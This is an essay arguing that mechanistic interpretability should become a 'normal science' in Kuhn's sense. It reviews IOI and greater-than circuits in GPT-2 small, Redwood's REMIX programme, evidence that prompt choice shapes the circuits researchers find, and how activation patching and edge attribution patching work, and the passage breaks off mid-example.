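# Interpretability as a Normal Science: Repeating Comparable Experiments Across Many Phenomena in Neural Networks

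## What the proposal says, and the background it needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. Developers train these networks on data instead of programming them by hand, so even they usually can't say how a network performs a given task. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this through the network's internal computations. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the aim is to specify those computations completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

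Much of the best-known work in interpretability consists of single detailed studies, in which a team picks one behaviour of one network, analyses it with methods of its own choosing, and publishes an explanation. Other researchers hope for much more. Tan (2024), in *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, describes a common justification for the field, that it will lead to a "grand unifying theory" of deep learning. The proposal is less ambitious than that, but it calls for more collective work than a single study. Researchers would pick many phenomena (behaviours of a network that call for explanation), run the same kind of small experiment on each, test the resulting explanations in the same way, and keep the results in a form that lets others compare them. Any one result might be dull, and the value would come from having dozens of comparable ones.

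These ideas come from several people. The empirical approach comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who in *Zoom In* investigated neural networks much as a biologist investigates an organism. They also made the comparison with Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, and credited Tom McGrath of DeepMind with pointing it out to them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried having many people work in parallel. In the winter of 2022–23, its REMIX programme brought in a larger group to explain behaviours of transformer models, using one shared method for stating and testing hypotheses. Redwood hoped this would produce "many more explanations of model behaviors". Tan's wording is closest to the whole proposal. Tan interprets Kuhn as saying that a paradigm is valuable because it forces "systematic study of a common set of phenomena in a standardised way", but the post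 containing this interpretation is mostly about which existing theories could serve as a paradigm.

### Kuhn's normal science

Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who trained as a physicist, defined normal science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) as research based firmly on past achievements that a scientific community accepts, for a time, as the foundation for its further work. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* were impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and they left plenty of problems for their followers to solve. Kuhn called such achievements paradigms.

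The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses in which Kuhn used the word "paradigm". In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values and even metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a model solution to a particular problem. Researchers use an exemplar to find new puzzles, decide how to approach them, and judge the answers. The narrow sense matters more for interpretability, because a single well-executed study of one behaviour could in principle serve as an exemplar.

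Kuhn also used the term "puzzle" for a problem that, like a crossword, people expect to solve with familiar methods. Normal science accumulates solutions because it works on such problems. Kuhn described most of it as mopping up. Scientists measure facts that are revealing according to the paradigm, more precisely and in more situations. They look for places where they can compare theory with observation. They also extend the paradigm to related cases where it is still unclear how it applies. Kuhn's example of this last activity is the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. The theory began with heating by mixture and by change of state, and experimenters then had to work out how it applied to friction, chemical combination and the compression of gases. The interpretability proposal most resembles this part of normal science. Extending a paradigm is different from replication, because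 Kuhn wrote that a paradigm is rarely something to copy and is more like a judicial decision that later cases refine.

Kuhn called puzzles that resist solution anomalies, and he observed that scientists mostly ignore them or explain them away. The community loses confidence only when troublesome anomalies pile up, or when one undermines a piece of equipment that everybody relies on. This loss of confidence is a crisis, and it may end in a revolution, in which a new paradigm replaces the old one.

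Research looks quite different before a field has its first paradigm. Kuhn's main examples are optics before Newton and electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. Writers on optics had no common body of belief to rely on, so each rebuilt the field from its foundations, chose observations that suited their theory, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. In electricity, one school took attraction and friction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. A third treated electricity as a fluid and concentrated on conduction, and its members' attempts to bottle the fluid led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory became the paradigm mainly because it explained the jar, even though it never accounted for the repulsion between two negatively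 charged bodies.

Facts collected without a paradigm usually don't form a coherent account. Kuhn mentions seventeenth-century natural histories of heat, which listed heating by mixture alongside the warmth of dung heaps, with no way to tell which would matter. Early writers on electricity almost never recorded that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it, because the effect looked mechanical.

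Borrowing Kuhn's term raises a difficulty, because in his account the shared achievement comes first and the comparable experiments follow from it. He denied that scientists find quantitative laws by piling up measurements without theoretical commitment. Before Coulomb, people had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb found one because he already believed that particles of electric fluid act on each other at a distance, and he built his apparatus to measure that force. A programme of standard experiments could therefore be premature if the standard measures the wrong thing. But Kuhn's history doesn't settle whether such a programme is premature. He conceded in his preface that his division between the periods before and after a paradigm was "much too schematic", since each early school already had something much like a paradigm of its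 own. The fluid theorists, for example, ran directed experiments well before the whole field agreed with them.

### The case for treating networks as natural objects

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability in 2020 with the fields Kuhn described as not yet having a paradigm. They saw no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Sharkey disputes this diagnosis in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience. Olah and colleagues' summary of Kuhn also conflates two situations by using "extraordinary science" both for a field that never had a paradigm and for one whose paradigm is in crisis. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the immature period separately. Unlike a field in crisis, which still has its old puzzles and instruments, a field that never had a paradigm has to find its own.

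Olah and colleagues worried most about the lack of a shared way to evaluate work. They named two proposals, each from a neighbouring discipline. Researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a fixed test that scores how well an interpretability method performs, while those from human-computer interaction tended to want user studies. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said a user study might measure, for example, whether people found an explanation useful or predicted the model's outputs better after seeing it. Olah accepted both approaches as valid. For saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, Olah thought the user's perspective might even make more sense, because it is hard to state rigorously what "influenced" means in a highly nonlinear function.

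The third option in *Zoom In* was natural science, in which a researcher makes an empirical claim about a particular network and the community asks whether it is true. The main reason to keep the approaches separate is that a benchmark or a user study can reward an explanation that is helpful but false. Olah and colleagues suspected that few people worked this way because it is very hard to make true and robust statements about a whole network, and unclear even what form the interesting ones would take. They therefore studied smaller parts of the network. They defined a feature as a function of the input that corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes), often just a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights,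 and that prediction can be tested and found wrong.

Their work on curve detectors shows how this goes in practice. These are neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved boundaries at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues tested this reading in seven ways:

- They optimised an image from scratch to excite the neuron, and got curves.
- They collected the photographs that excited it most, which also contained curves at the expected angle.
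- They drew artificial curves and found that the neuron responded near its own orientation and hardly at all to straight lines or sharp corners.
- They rotated photographs, and watched one detector fall silent as the detector for the next orientation became active.
- They read a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights.
- They checked which later neurons used the output, and found detectors for circles, spirals and similar shapes.
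- They set weights by hand according to their understanding, and the result behaved much like the original.

Olah and colleagues noted that none of the tests in this list is specific to curves. With some adjustments, they could apply all seven to high-low frequency detectors, a less intuitive family of neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Applying one set of tests to two phenomena is a small version of the proposal. But several of the tests became laborious for a neuron that detects dog heads at any angle. Some neurons were also polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things (one fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars), and these are much harder to reason about. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The essay also reported the results of the seven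 tests as judgements, without a common score, so a reader could conclude that both explanations held up but couldn't tell whether one held up better than the other.

Working on small circuits also limits scope. Olah estimated in the 2021 interview that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues hoped that statements about a model's behaviour could eventually be broken down into statements about circuits. For this to work across many models, some features and circuits would have to recur from network to network. The claim that they do is known as universality, and Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for it.

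### A strange kind of natural science

A neural network is odd to study empirically because its makers already have a complete description of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason. Natural sciences such as physics study objects that people did not make, while formal sciences such as algebra study abstract systems and proceed by proof. A trained network is artificial and abstract, a deterministic function from inputs to outputs, but researchers run experiments on it.

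Anyone with access to a network's weights can compute every internal value for any input, without measurement error, and can change any value at any point in the computation and observe the effect. The experiment repeats exactly, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A neuroscientist, by contrast, can usually record only a few neurons, for a limited set of stimuli. Olah pointed out in the interview that researchers can also all study an identical network, so one organisation can catalogue its parts and everybody else can look them up. OpenAI did this for several vision models with a website called Microscope.

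Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr to argue that researchers can't simply deduce the explanation. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and its physical implementation. For neural networks we know essentially everything about the implementation, which is a long series of matrix multiplications, but that isn't enough to work out which algorithm the multiplications carry out. The variables that would make the algorithm intelligible are usually not individual neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Unlike physicists, who have to find mathematics that fits their observations, interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and need observations to make sense of it.

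I think this is the best reason to believe that a programme of repeated experiments is feasible in interpretability, since repeating an experiment takes few resources and the instruments add almost no noise. It is weaker evidence that the results would agree. Exact repeatability means that the same calculation on the same weights gives the same number. Using different sentences, or disabling part of the network in a different way, changes the calculation, so the result may differ for reasons other than error.

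### The parts of a transformer

*Zoom In* dealt with vision models, but most later circuit work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a useful reference case. Researchers have studied it heavily because it is tiny by current standards.

A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and then updates these vectors in a sequence of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Heads and MLP blocks don't overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it:

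vector after the layer = vector before + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP block

Because the heads' outputs are added together, it makes sense to ask what one head contributed, and to remove or replace that contribution while leaving the rest of the layer in place. The change will still affect later layers.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one. The comparisons give a set of positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what the head moves. Researchers often call these two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit, after a mathematical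 framework that the AI company Anthropic published in 2021. "Circuit" has a narrower meaning here than in *Zoom In*.

An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer.

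Weights are the numbers that training fixes, and activations are the numbers the model computes for each input. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 12 MLP blocks. Many transformer studies treat these 156 components as the units of a circuit, whereas *Zoom In* used features. Using components is convenient because the list is the same for every researcher and every phenomenon. But components are coarse units, because a head can do several unrelated jobs, just as a polysemantic neuron can. Two circuits that contain the same head may therefore use it differently.

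### Indirect object identification

One phenomenon comes up again and again in this literature. Kevin Wang and colleagues, working with Redwood Research, studied it in GPT-2 small in 2022 under the name indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives an unfinished sentence:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

A reader would complete the sentence with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small. Mary receives the drink, so she is the indirect object of the second clause. John is the subject of that clause, and his name appears twice in the sentence. The task is to predict the name that appears only once.

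Researchers usually score the model with the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Under softmax this has a simple meaning:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

A difference of zero means that the model gives the two names equal probability, and a difference of 3 means that it gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". The measure ignores all other words, which helps isolate the choice between the names, but it can't show whether an intervention has made a third word more likely than either.

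IOI suits repeated experiments because the answer is usually a single token, and a template with interchangeable names, places and objects yields thousands of sentences with the same structure. It is also easy to construct a comparison sentence without the crucial information. For example, if Anna gives the drink instead of John, no name repeats, and the grammar no longer favours Mary over John.

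One rule that solves the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. But this rule only describes the behaviour, and a network could get the same answers another way. For instance, if the test sentences always put Mary before John, it could favour whichever name came first. Careful experimenters therefore vary the order of the names, and then examine the network's internal workings.

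## Choosing which phenomena to study

Olah and colleagues started with a part of a network, such as a neuron, and worked out what it responded to. In most circuit studies of language models, researchers instead start with a behaviour and look for the parts of the model responsible for it. They therefore have to choose the behaviour first, and every later result depends on that choice.

### From a behaviour to an experiment

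A study of this kind needs a narrow behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a number for how strongly the model shows it. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, give a good example of how much work this takes. They wanted to know how GPT-2 small handles mathematics, which is far too broad to test. So they settled on whether the model puts the end of an event after its start:

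*The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*

Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Thousands of such prompts came from one template, filled in with 120 nouns for things that have a duration ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage") and start years from the twelfth century to the eighteenth.

Hanna and colleagues excluded every year that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The year 1700, for example, is a single token, so it is never split into "17" and "00" in ordinary text, and the model shouldn't be expected to produce that sequence. They also excluded the first and last usable start year of each century, because each prompt needs at least one right and one wrong answer.

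Their main measure was the probability difference:

P(years after the start year) − P(years up to and including the start year)

The first measure runs from −1 to 1. A model that always answered "99" would do very well on it, so the paper adds a second measure to check that the answer depends on the start year. This second measure is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on the first measure and 6.0% on the second.

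GPT-2 small also gives less probability to years more than about 15 to 20 after the start year, which probably reflects how long wars and pilgrimages last in its training text. The probability difference counts 1733 and 1798 as equally correct, so an explanation can score well on it without accounting for this drop.

Once they had settled on the behaviour, Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuit by feeding parts of the network a comparison prompt whose start year ended in 01. They found a circuit of four MLP blocks and seven attention heads. When almost everything else in the model received the comparison prompt, these components still produced 89.5% of the original probability difference. The same circuit was active on some related tasks that call for a larger number.

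### REMIX

Hanna and Liu did this work in REMIX, a month-long programme run by Redwood Research. Redwood wanted to produce research results, train people it might hire, and practise running a large collaborative project in case AI alignment ever needs a huge one. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, a co-author of the IOI paper, guessed that the results alone would justify the programme. But he saw strong reasons to doubt that guess, and said that the training and the experience were part of the reason for running it.

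Participants didn't need a background in interpretability. They spent the first week learning Redwood's methods and software. After that they investigated behaviours, explained their findings to the others and criticised the others' findings. By default, Redwood's staff directed the research.

The organisers gave three reasons for thinking that parallel work had become possible. The first was causal scrubbing, a method that automatically derives tests from a stated hypothesis about a network. Before then, there was no clear standard of evidence for explanations, and they expected a large group to produce unreliable ones. Although causal scrubbing can only reject a hypothesis, not confirm it, they thought it would make reviewing everyone's work far more efficient.

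Redwood also had several worked examples by then. One was the IOI study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues believed was the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. The third development was a software library for quickly specifying complicated interventions, which had been painful and error-prone with other tools. In Kuhn's terms, Redwood thought it had exemplars, an instrument and a shared way to judge answers, at least within one organisation.

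It still needed behaviours to explain, and asked the public for suggestions. Redwood Research described the ideal task with three criteria:

- It occurs in the model's training text. Ideally a regular expression, which is a pattern for searching text, could pick out every instance.
- A simple heuristic gives the answer, preferably one that somebody could write as a short Python function. For acronyms, the heuristic is to take the first letter of each capitalised word and then close the parenthesis. It may fail on some instances.
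- GPT-2 small follows the heuristic. The expected answer doesn't have to be the model's top choice, as long as it gets enough probability.

Acronyms and induction met these criteria best. Induction means repeating whatever followed a token the last time it appeared, which helps with names like Tchaikovsky that take several tokens. IOI did slightly worse because it is hard to find all its instances in a corpus. Redwood's list also included subject-verb agreement, email addresses and the numbering of citations. Redwood was less excited about closing brackets and close variations of known examples, although its list included an IOI task with more than two names. Readers sent in more ideas. One reader noticed that GPT-2 small tends to continue "from 1874 to" with a later year, which is very close to the behaviour that Hanna and colleagues explained.

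The greater-than study is the clearest product of REMIX. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates part of the search for circuits, also credits REMIX with making the work possible and mentions a prototype from the programme. Together, the two papers provide one new explanation and one tool, well short of the many comparable explanations Redwood had hoped for. Even the greater-than and IOI studies aren't easy to compare, because the greater-than study reports a difference in probability across many years, while the IOI study usually reports a difference in logits between two names.

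Other researchers later studied at least one item on the list. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced the prediction of three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 small to 8 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into three groups by role.

### Streetlight interpretability

While Redwood was still recruiting for REMIX, Shlegeris criticised its choice of behaviours that it expected to be easy to interpret. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where it is easiest to look, and said the chosen behaviours were "unrepresentatively easy".

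The second criterion on Redwood's list more or less guarantees this. The rules for IOI and acronyms each fit in one sentence, and Shlegeris suspected that such cases are exceptions. He thought models mostly get their performance from "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". His counterexample was the choice between "is" and "was". The next word depends on the likely tense of the passage, and clues to the tense may appear anywhere in the preceding text. Redwood's preliminary attempts to explain how a model chooses indicated that it relies on a huge number of small effects. Shlegeris guessed that this is closer to what language models usually do than IOI is.

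If he is right, we won't learn much about networks in general by studying more phenomena of the same sort. Suppose researchers collect twenty circuits for behaviours with one-sentence rules and find that all twenty are small. Circuits in transformers might generally be small, or the result might come from how the researchers chose the behaviours. They couldn't tell which by studying a twenty-first behaviour chosen in the same way.

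Shlegeris also considered whether this kind of work has steeply diminishing returns. He was still learning from new examples, but he thought it plausible that this would slow down around "ten more projects" later. Even so, he thought the work was worth doing as a way to explore in depth a part of the problem that he strongly suspected was solvable.

Scientists in Kuhn's normal science also pick puzzles they expect to solve, but their paradigm gives them some reason to think the next case will resemble the last, as the caloric theory did with friction. Interpretability researchers have no comparable reason to expect indirect object identification (IOI) to resemble the choice between "is" and "was", except that the same network does both.

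### How much the prompts decide

A second problem is that researchers study a behaviour such as "indirect object identification" only through a particular set of prompts, and other prompts might have led to a different circuit. Choosing a harder behaviour wouldn't remove this problem.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this directly by writing 32 variants of four tasks from earlier circuit studies. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the contents of one box. Some variants were more complex (a third person in the IOI sentence), some had different syntax (the names in the other order), and some had different vocabulary ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of Mary and John). The models were GPT-2 small and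 two larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not every model was good enough at every task.

For each variant, they used an automatic method to rank the network's edges, which are the direct connections from one component to a later one. They kept the top 5%, which in GPT-2 small is about 1,600 of 32,491 edges. Then they compared the resulting circuits in two ways.

One comparison was structural. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across variants of one task, the mean overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Those figures look low, but they need a baseline. Rai and colleagues also split the prompts of a single variant in half and found a circuit on each half, and these two circuits overlapped by only 0.58. For circuits of equal size it is easy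 to convert an overlap J into the share of edges they have in common, which is 2J / (1 + J):

| Circuits compared | Jaccard overlap | Share of edges in common |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of 5% of the edges | 0.026 | 5% |
| IOI in GPT-2 small, names and letters | 0.30 | 46% |
| IOI in GPT-2 small, mean across levels of complexity | 0.54 | about 70% |
| Two halves of the same variant | 0.58 | 73% |
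| Entity binding in Llama, mean across levels of complexity | 0.66 | about 80% |

Much of the disagreement between variants is therefore no larger than the disagreement between two samples of the same prompts. The halves contain fewer prompts, so a full-sized repeat might well have an overlap above 0.58. Even so, an overlap of 0.54 is only weak evidence that a model handles two variants differently, while an overlap of 0.30 is much stronger evidence.

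Rai and colleagues also compared the circuits by function. They measured how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers when everything outside it receives a corrupted prompt, and whether a circuit from one variant still works on another. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from two-person IOI sentences recovers 73% on sentences of that type and 42% on sentences with three people. The circuit from the three-person sentences recovers only 56% on those same sentences, so only 14 points of the 31-point drop come from using the wrong circuit. GPT-2 small is also worse at the three-person version, with 61% accuracy against nearly 100% on the two-person version.

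Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only when a circuit performed worse than the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so these totals mostly describe that task.

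Cases where a circuit transfers in only one direction are the most common and perhaps the most informative. In GPT-2 small, reversing the order of the names in the opening clause can produce one. On "When John and Mary" sentences, the circuit found on "When Mary and John" sentences recovers 52%, while the circuit found on the "When John and Mary" sentences themselves recovers 85%. In the other direction, the transferred circuit recovers only four points less than the original. The method probably missed edges in the first set of prompts that the second set needs, rather than finding two separate mechanisms.

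Rai and colleagues propose distinct mechanisms only for the seven pairs that fail in both directions. Three of these pairs, one in each model, come from replacing names with letters in IOI, which changes the labels for the people but not the grammar of the sentence. In the passive variant, the model has to complete "John was given drink by" with "Mary". Rai and colleagues say this preserves the roles of giver and recipient, but it reverses them, since Mary now gives the drink and is no longer an indirect object. Yet in GPT-2 small the circuits for two-person and passive sentences work on each other's prompts about as well as the native circuits do. Whether a prompt fits the name "indirect object identification" evidently doesn't determine whether the same circuit works on it in this network.

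The earlier *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found the IOI circuit more stable. It tested GPT-2 small on variants that repeat the indirect object's name, so that discarding the repeated name no longer works. The circuit reused its core components and mostly just gained some input edges. The two findings are compatible if the same heads do similar work but receive their input from different places. The circuit would then look stable when researchers compare its heads but not when they compare its edges.

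Rai and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, giving the method prompts from two tasks at once. In Llama, the circuit for addition recovers 92% on addition and nothing on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding recovers 60% on its own task and 12% on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of the prompts recovers 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. With their main method, the mixed circuit did reasonably well on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. A cruder method did not reproduce this in two of nine cases. The mixed circuits consisted almost entirely of edges from the two separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score could not tell that it covered two unrelated tasks, and the same could happen unnoticed within what a researcher regards as one task.

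Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, postpones deciding what counts as one phenomenon. It calculates how much the model relies on each edge for each prompt, groups prompts with similar profiles, and finds a circuit for each group. On a mixture of IOI and sequence prompts, the method found seven groups for GPT-2 small. None contained prompts from both tasks, and the two-person, three-person and letter versions of IOI fell into separate groups. With 5% of the edges, the resulting circuits recovered 86% of the model's performance, compared with 64% for a single circuit.

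That gain is partly an artefact, because the evaluation lets each prompt use whichever of the seven circuits suits it best. Circuits found from random groups of prompts also beat the single circuit by a wide margin. But those circuits worked about equally well on all kinds of prompt, whereas each data-driven circuit worked on one recognisable kind. The data-driven grouping seems to reflect something real about the network. But it can only sort the prompts it receives, and in these experiments people had written all of them from templates.

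### What heads do on ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining what a chosen attention head does across the full range of text a model handles, rather than starting with templates. They applied it to Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows where a head attends in the examples that activate it most, tests whether its queries, keys and outputs form clusters, and breaks down its attention into contributions from features.

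One of the heads was already known from a study of how the model decides where to break a line. It attends from one newline to the previous one and helps calculate the width of the current line. On ordinary text, it also showed two other behaviours. When the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters inside the head and together accounted for most of the examples. A researcher who tested only line-breaking prompts would have described the first behaviour correctly but missed the other two.

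Even "years" was too broad a description. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the feature analysis had suggested a limit.

A different head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues think the head does a single, more general job, of which selecting the right option is a special case. They think it helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model is about to mention. They call this their best guess and say they aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every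 example.

Narrow prompts also helped with another head. Its attention between places and people in ordinary text made little sense, so Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, with one city that doesn't. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The pattern was hard to see in ordinary text, where many examples didn't clearly fit. In one puzzling example, from a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", to which an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head attends between mismatched places. They could hardly have formed that hypothesis without the artificial sentences.

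Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full distribution "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". Their cases show that mismatches happen, but four heads can't show how often. They chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly, and they usually find heads by looking for extreme values on some metric, since those heads are often interpretable. This way of choosing components also introduces a streetlight effect, because it favours the ones that are easier to interpret.

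The phenomena in both studies are real. GPT-2 small does prefer "Mary", and the line-width head does track newlines. But the prompts largely determine where a phenomenon appears to begin and end, and researchers who publish circuits usually take that boundary from their prompt template.

### A fairer sample

Redwood's requirement of a simple heuristic makes the sample less representative than any of its other criteria, and the experiment doesn't depend on it. "Is" and "was" are common words of one token each, and the logit difference between them is as easy to measure as the one between "Mary" and "John". A researcher could run the same search for components on both tasks, and the difficulty would be in explaining what the components do once they are found.

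Researchers could therefore sample phenomena from text instead of relying on the ones they think of. For GPT-2, whose training data isn't public, they could use OpenWebText, an open recreation of that data. They could pick random positions in the text, keep those where the model gives the right word a clearly higher probability than a plausible alternative, and try to explain the difference, whatever it involves. Where a regular expression can find a behaviour, they could also measure how much text it covers. This would show whether a dozen solved cases account for a tenth of the model's predictions or a tiny fraction of them.

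Researchers would also have to publish their failures. Shlegeris mentioned the failed attempt on "is" and "was" only in passing, as a reason for doubt. If it were listed alongside other attempts, with its prompts and measured effects, it would help establish what proportion of behaviours have a compact explanation.

Each phenomenon would also need several variants, chosen before anyone has seen a circuit. Redwood was least excited about such variants in 2022, but the results of Rai and colleagues are a strong reason to include them. Splitting each variant's prompts in half, as they did, takes little work and shows how much agreement to expect when nothing has changed. Checking a circuit's heads on ordinary text would catch cases like the line-width head. Luger and colleagues have released the interface of their tool, along with a version that covers every head in the small open model Gemma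 3 1B.

Even with random sampling, a researcher has to choose the plausible alternative to the right word. Comparing "was" with "is" mostly tests tense, while comparing it with "were" mostly tests number, so the same position in the same text could lead to two different circuits.

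## The shared experiment: patching, its settings and a common benchmark

Once researchers have a behaviour, some prompts and a score, they need to find the parts of the network responsible for the behaviour. In transformers they mostly do this with activation patching: they copy a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Patching is the best candidate for an experiment that every study could share, because it works on any behaviour with a numerical score and needs only the model's weights and pairs of prompts.

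### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model. For IOI they could look like this:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model reads a similar prompt with the crucial information changed. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer becomes "John".
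3. **Patched run.** The model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value from the clean run.

Later layers then compute with the patched value. If the model moves back towards "Mary", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure how far it moves, researchers compare the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), in the three runs:

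patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, so this one head restores 75% of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a negative effect means it pushed the model further towards "John". Dividing by the gap makes effects from different behaviours look comparable but hides the size of the gap, since a head that restores 0.3 out of 0.4 logits also gets 75%.

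The researcher repeats the patched run for every head, averages over many prompts and ranks the heads. The ranking has no natural cut-off, so Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The detected heads form a candidate circuit, which the researcher then tests as a whole, for example by giving everything outside it the corrupted prompt, as in the greater-than study. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the search exploratory and the test of the whole circuit confirmatory.

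Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the version above denoising. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows which ones are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can give different results even in a tiny circuit. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, because breaking either one breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while the word "Peace" is still corrupted. When two components can each produce the behaviour alone, noising them one at a time misses both, because the other one still works.

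### A cheaper approximation

Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time is quick, but testing its 32,491 edges this way takes much longer. According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, exact patching requires two forward passes per edge and prompt. With 1,000 prompts, testing every edge therefore takes about 65 million passes for one behaviour in a very small model.

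Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. For an edge from a sender to a receiver, the estimate is a product of two vectors:

estimated change in loss = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · (gradient of the loss at the receiver's input)

The loss is usually the score with its sign reversed. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the receiver's input moves slightly, and the other factor is how far the corruption moves that input. This works well if the loss changes at a steady rate over that distance.

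The slope of the loss often changes as an activation is corrupted. In a simplified, invented example, corruption lowers a single activation from 10 to 0. The loss stays flat until the activation reaches 7, then rises by 1 for each further unit the activation falls. The true effect is 7, but EAP uses only the slope at 10, which is zero, so it estimates the edge's effect as zero.

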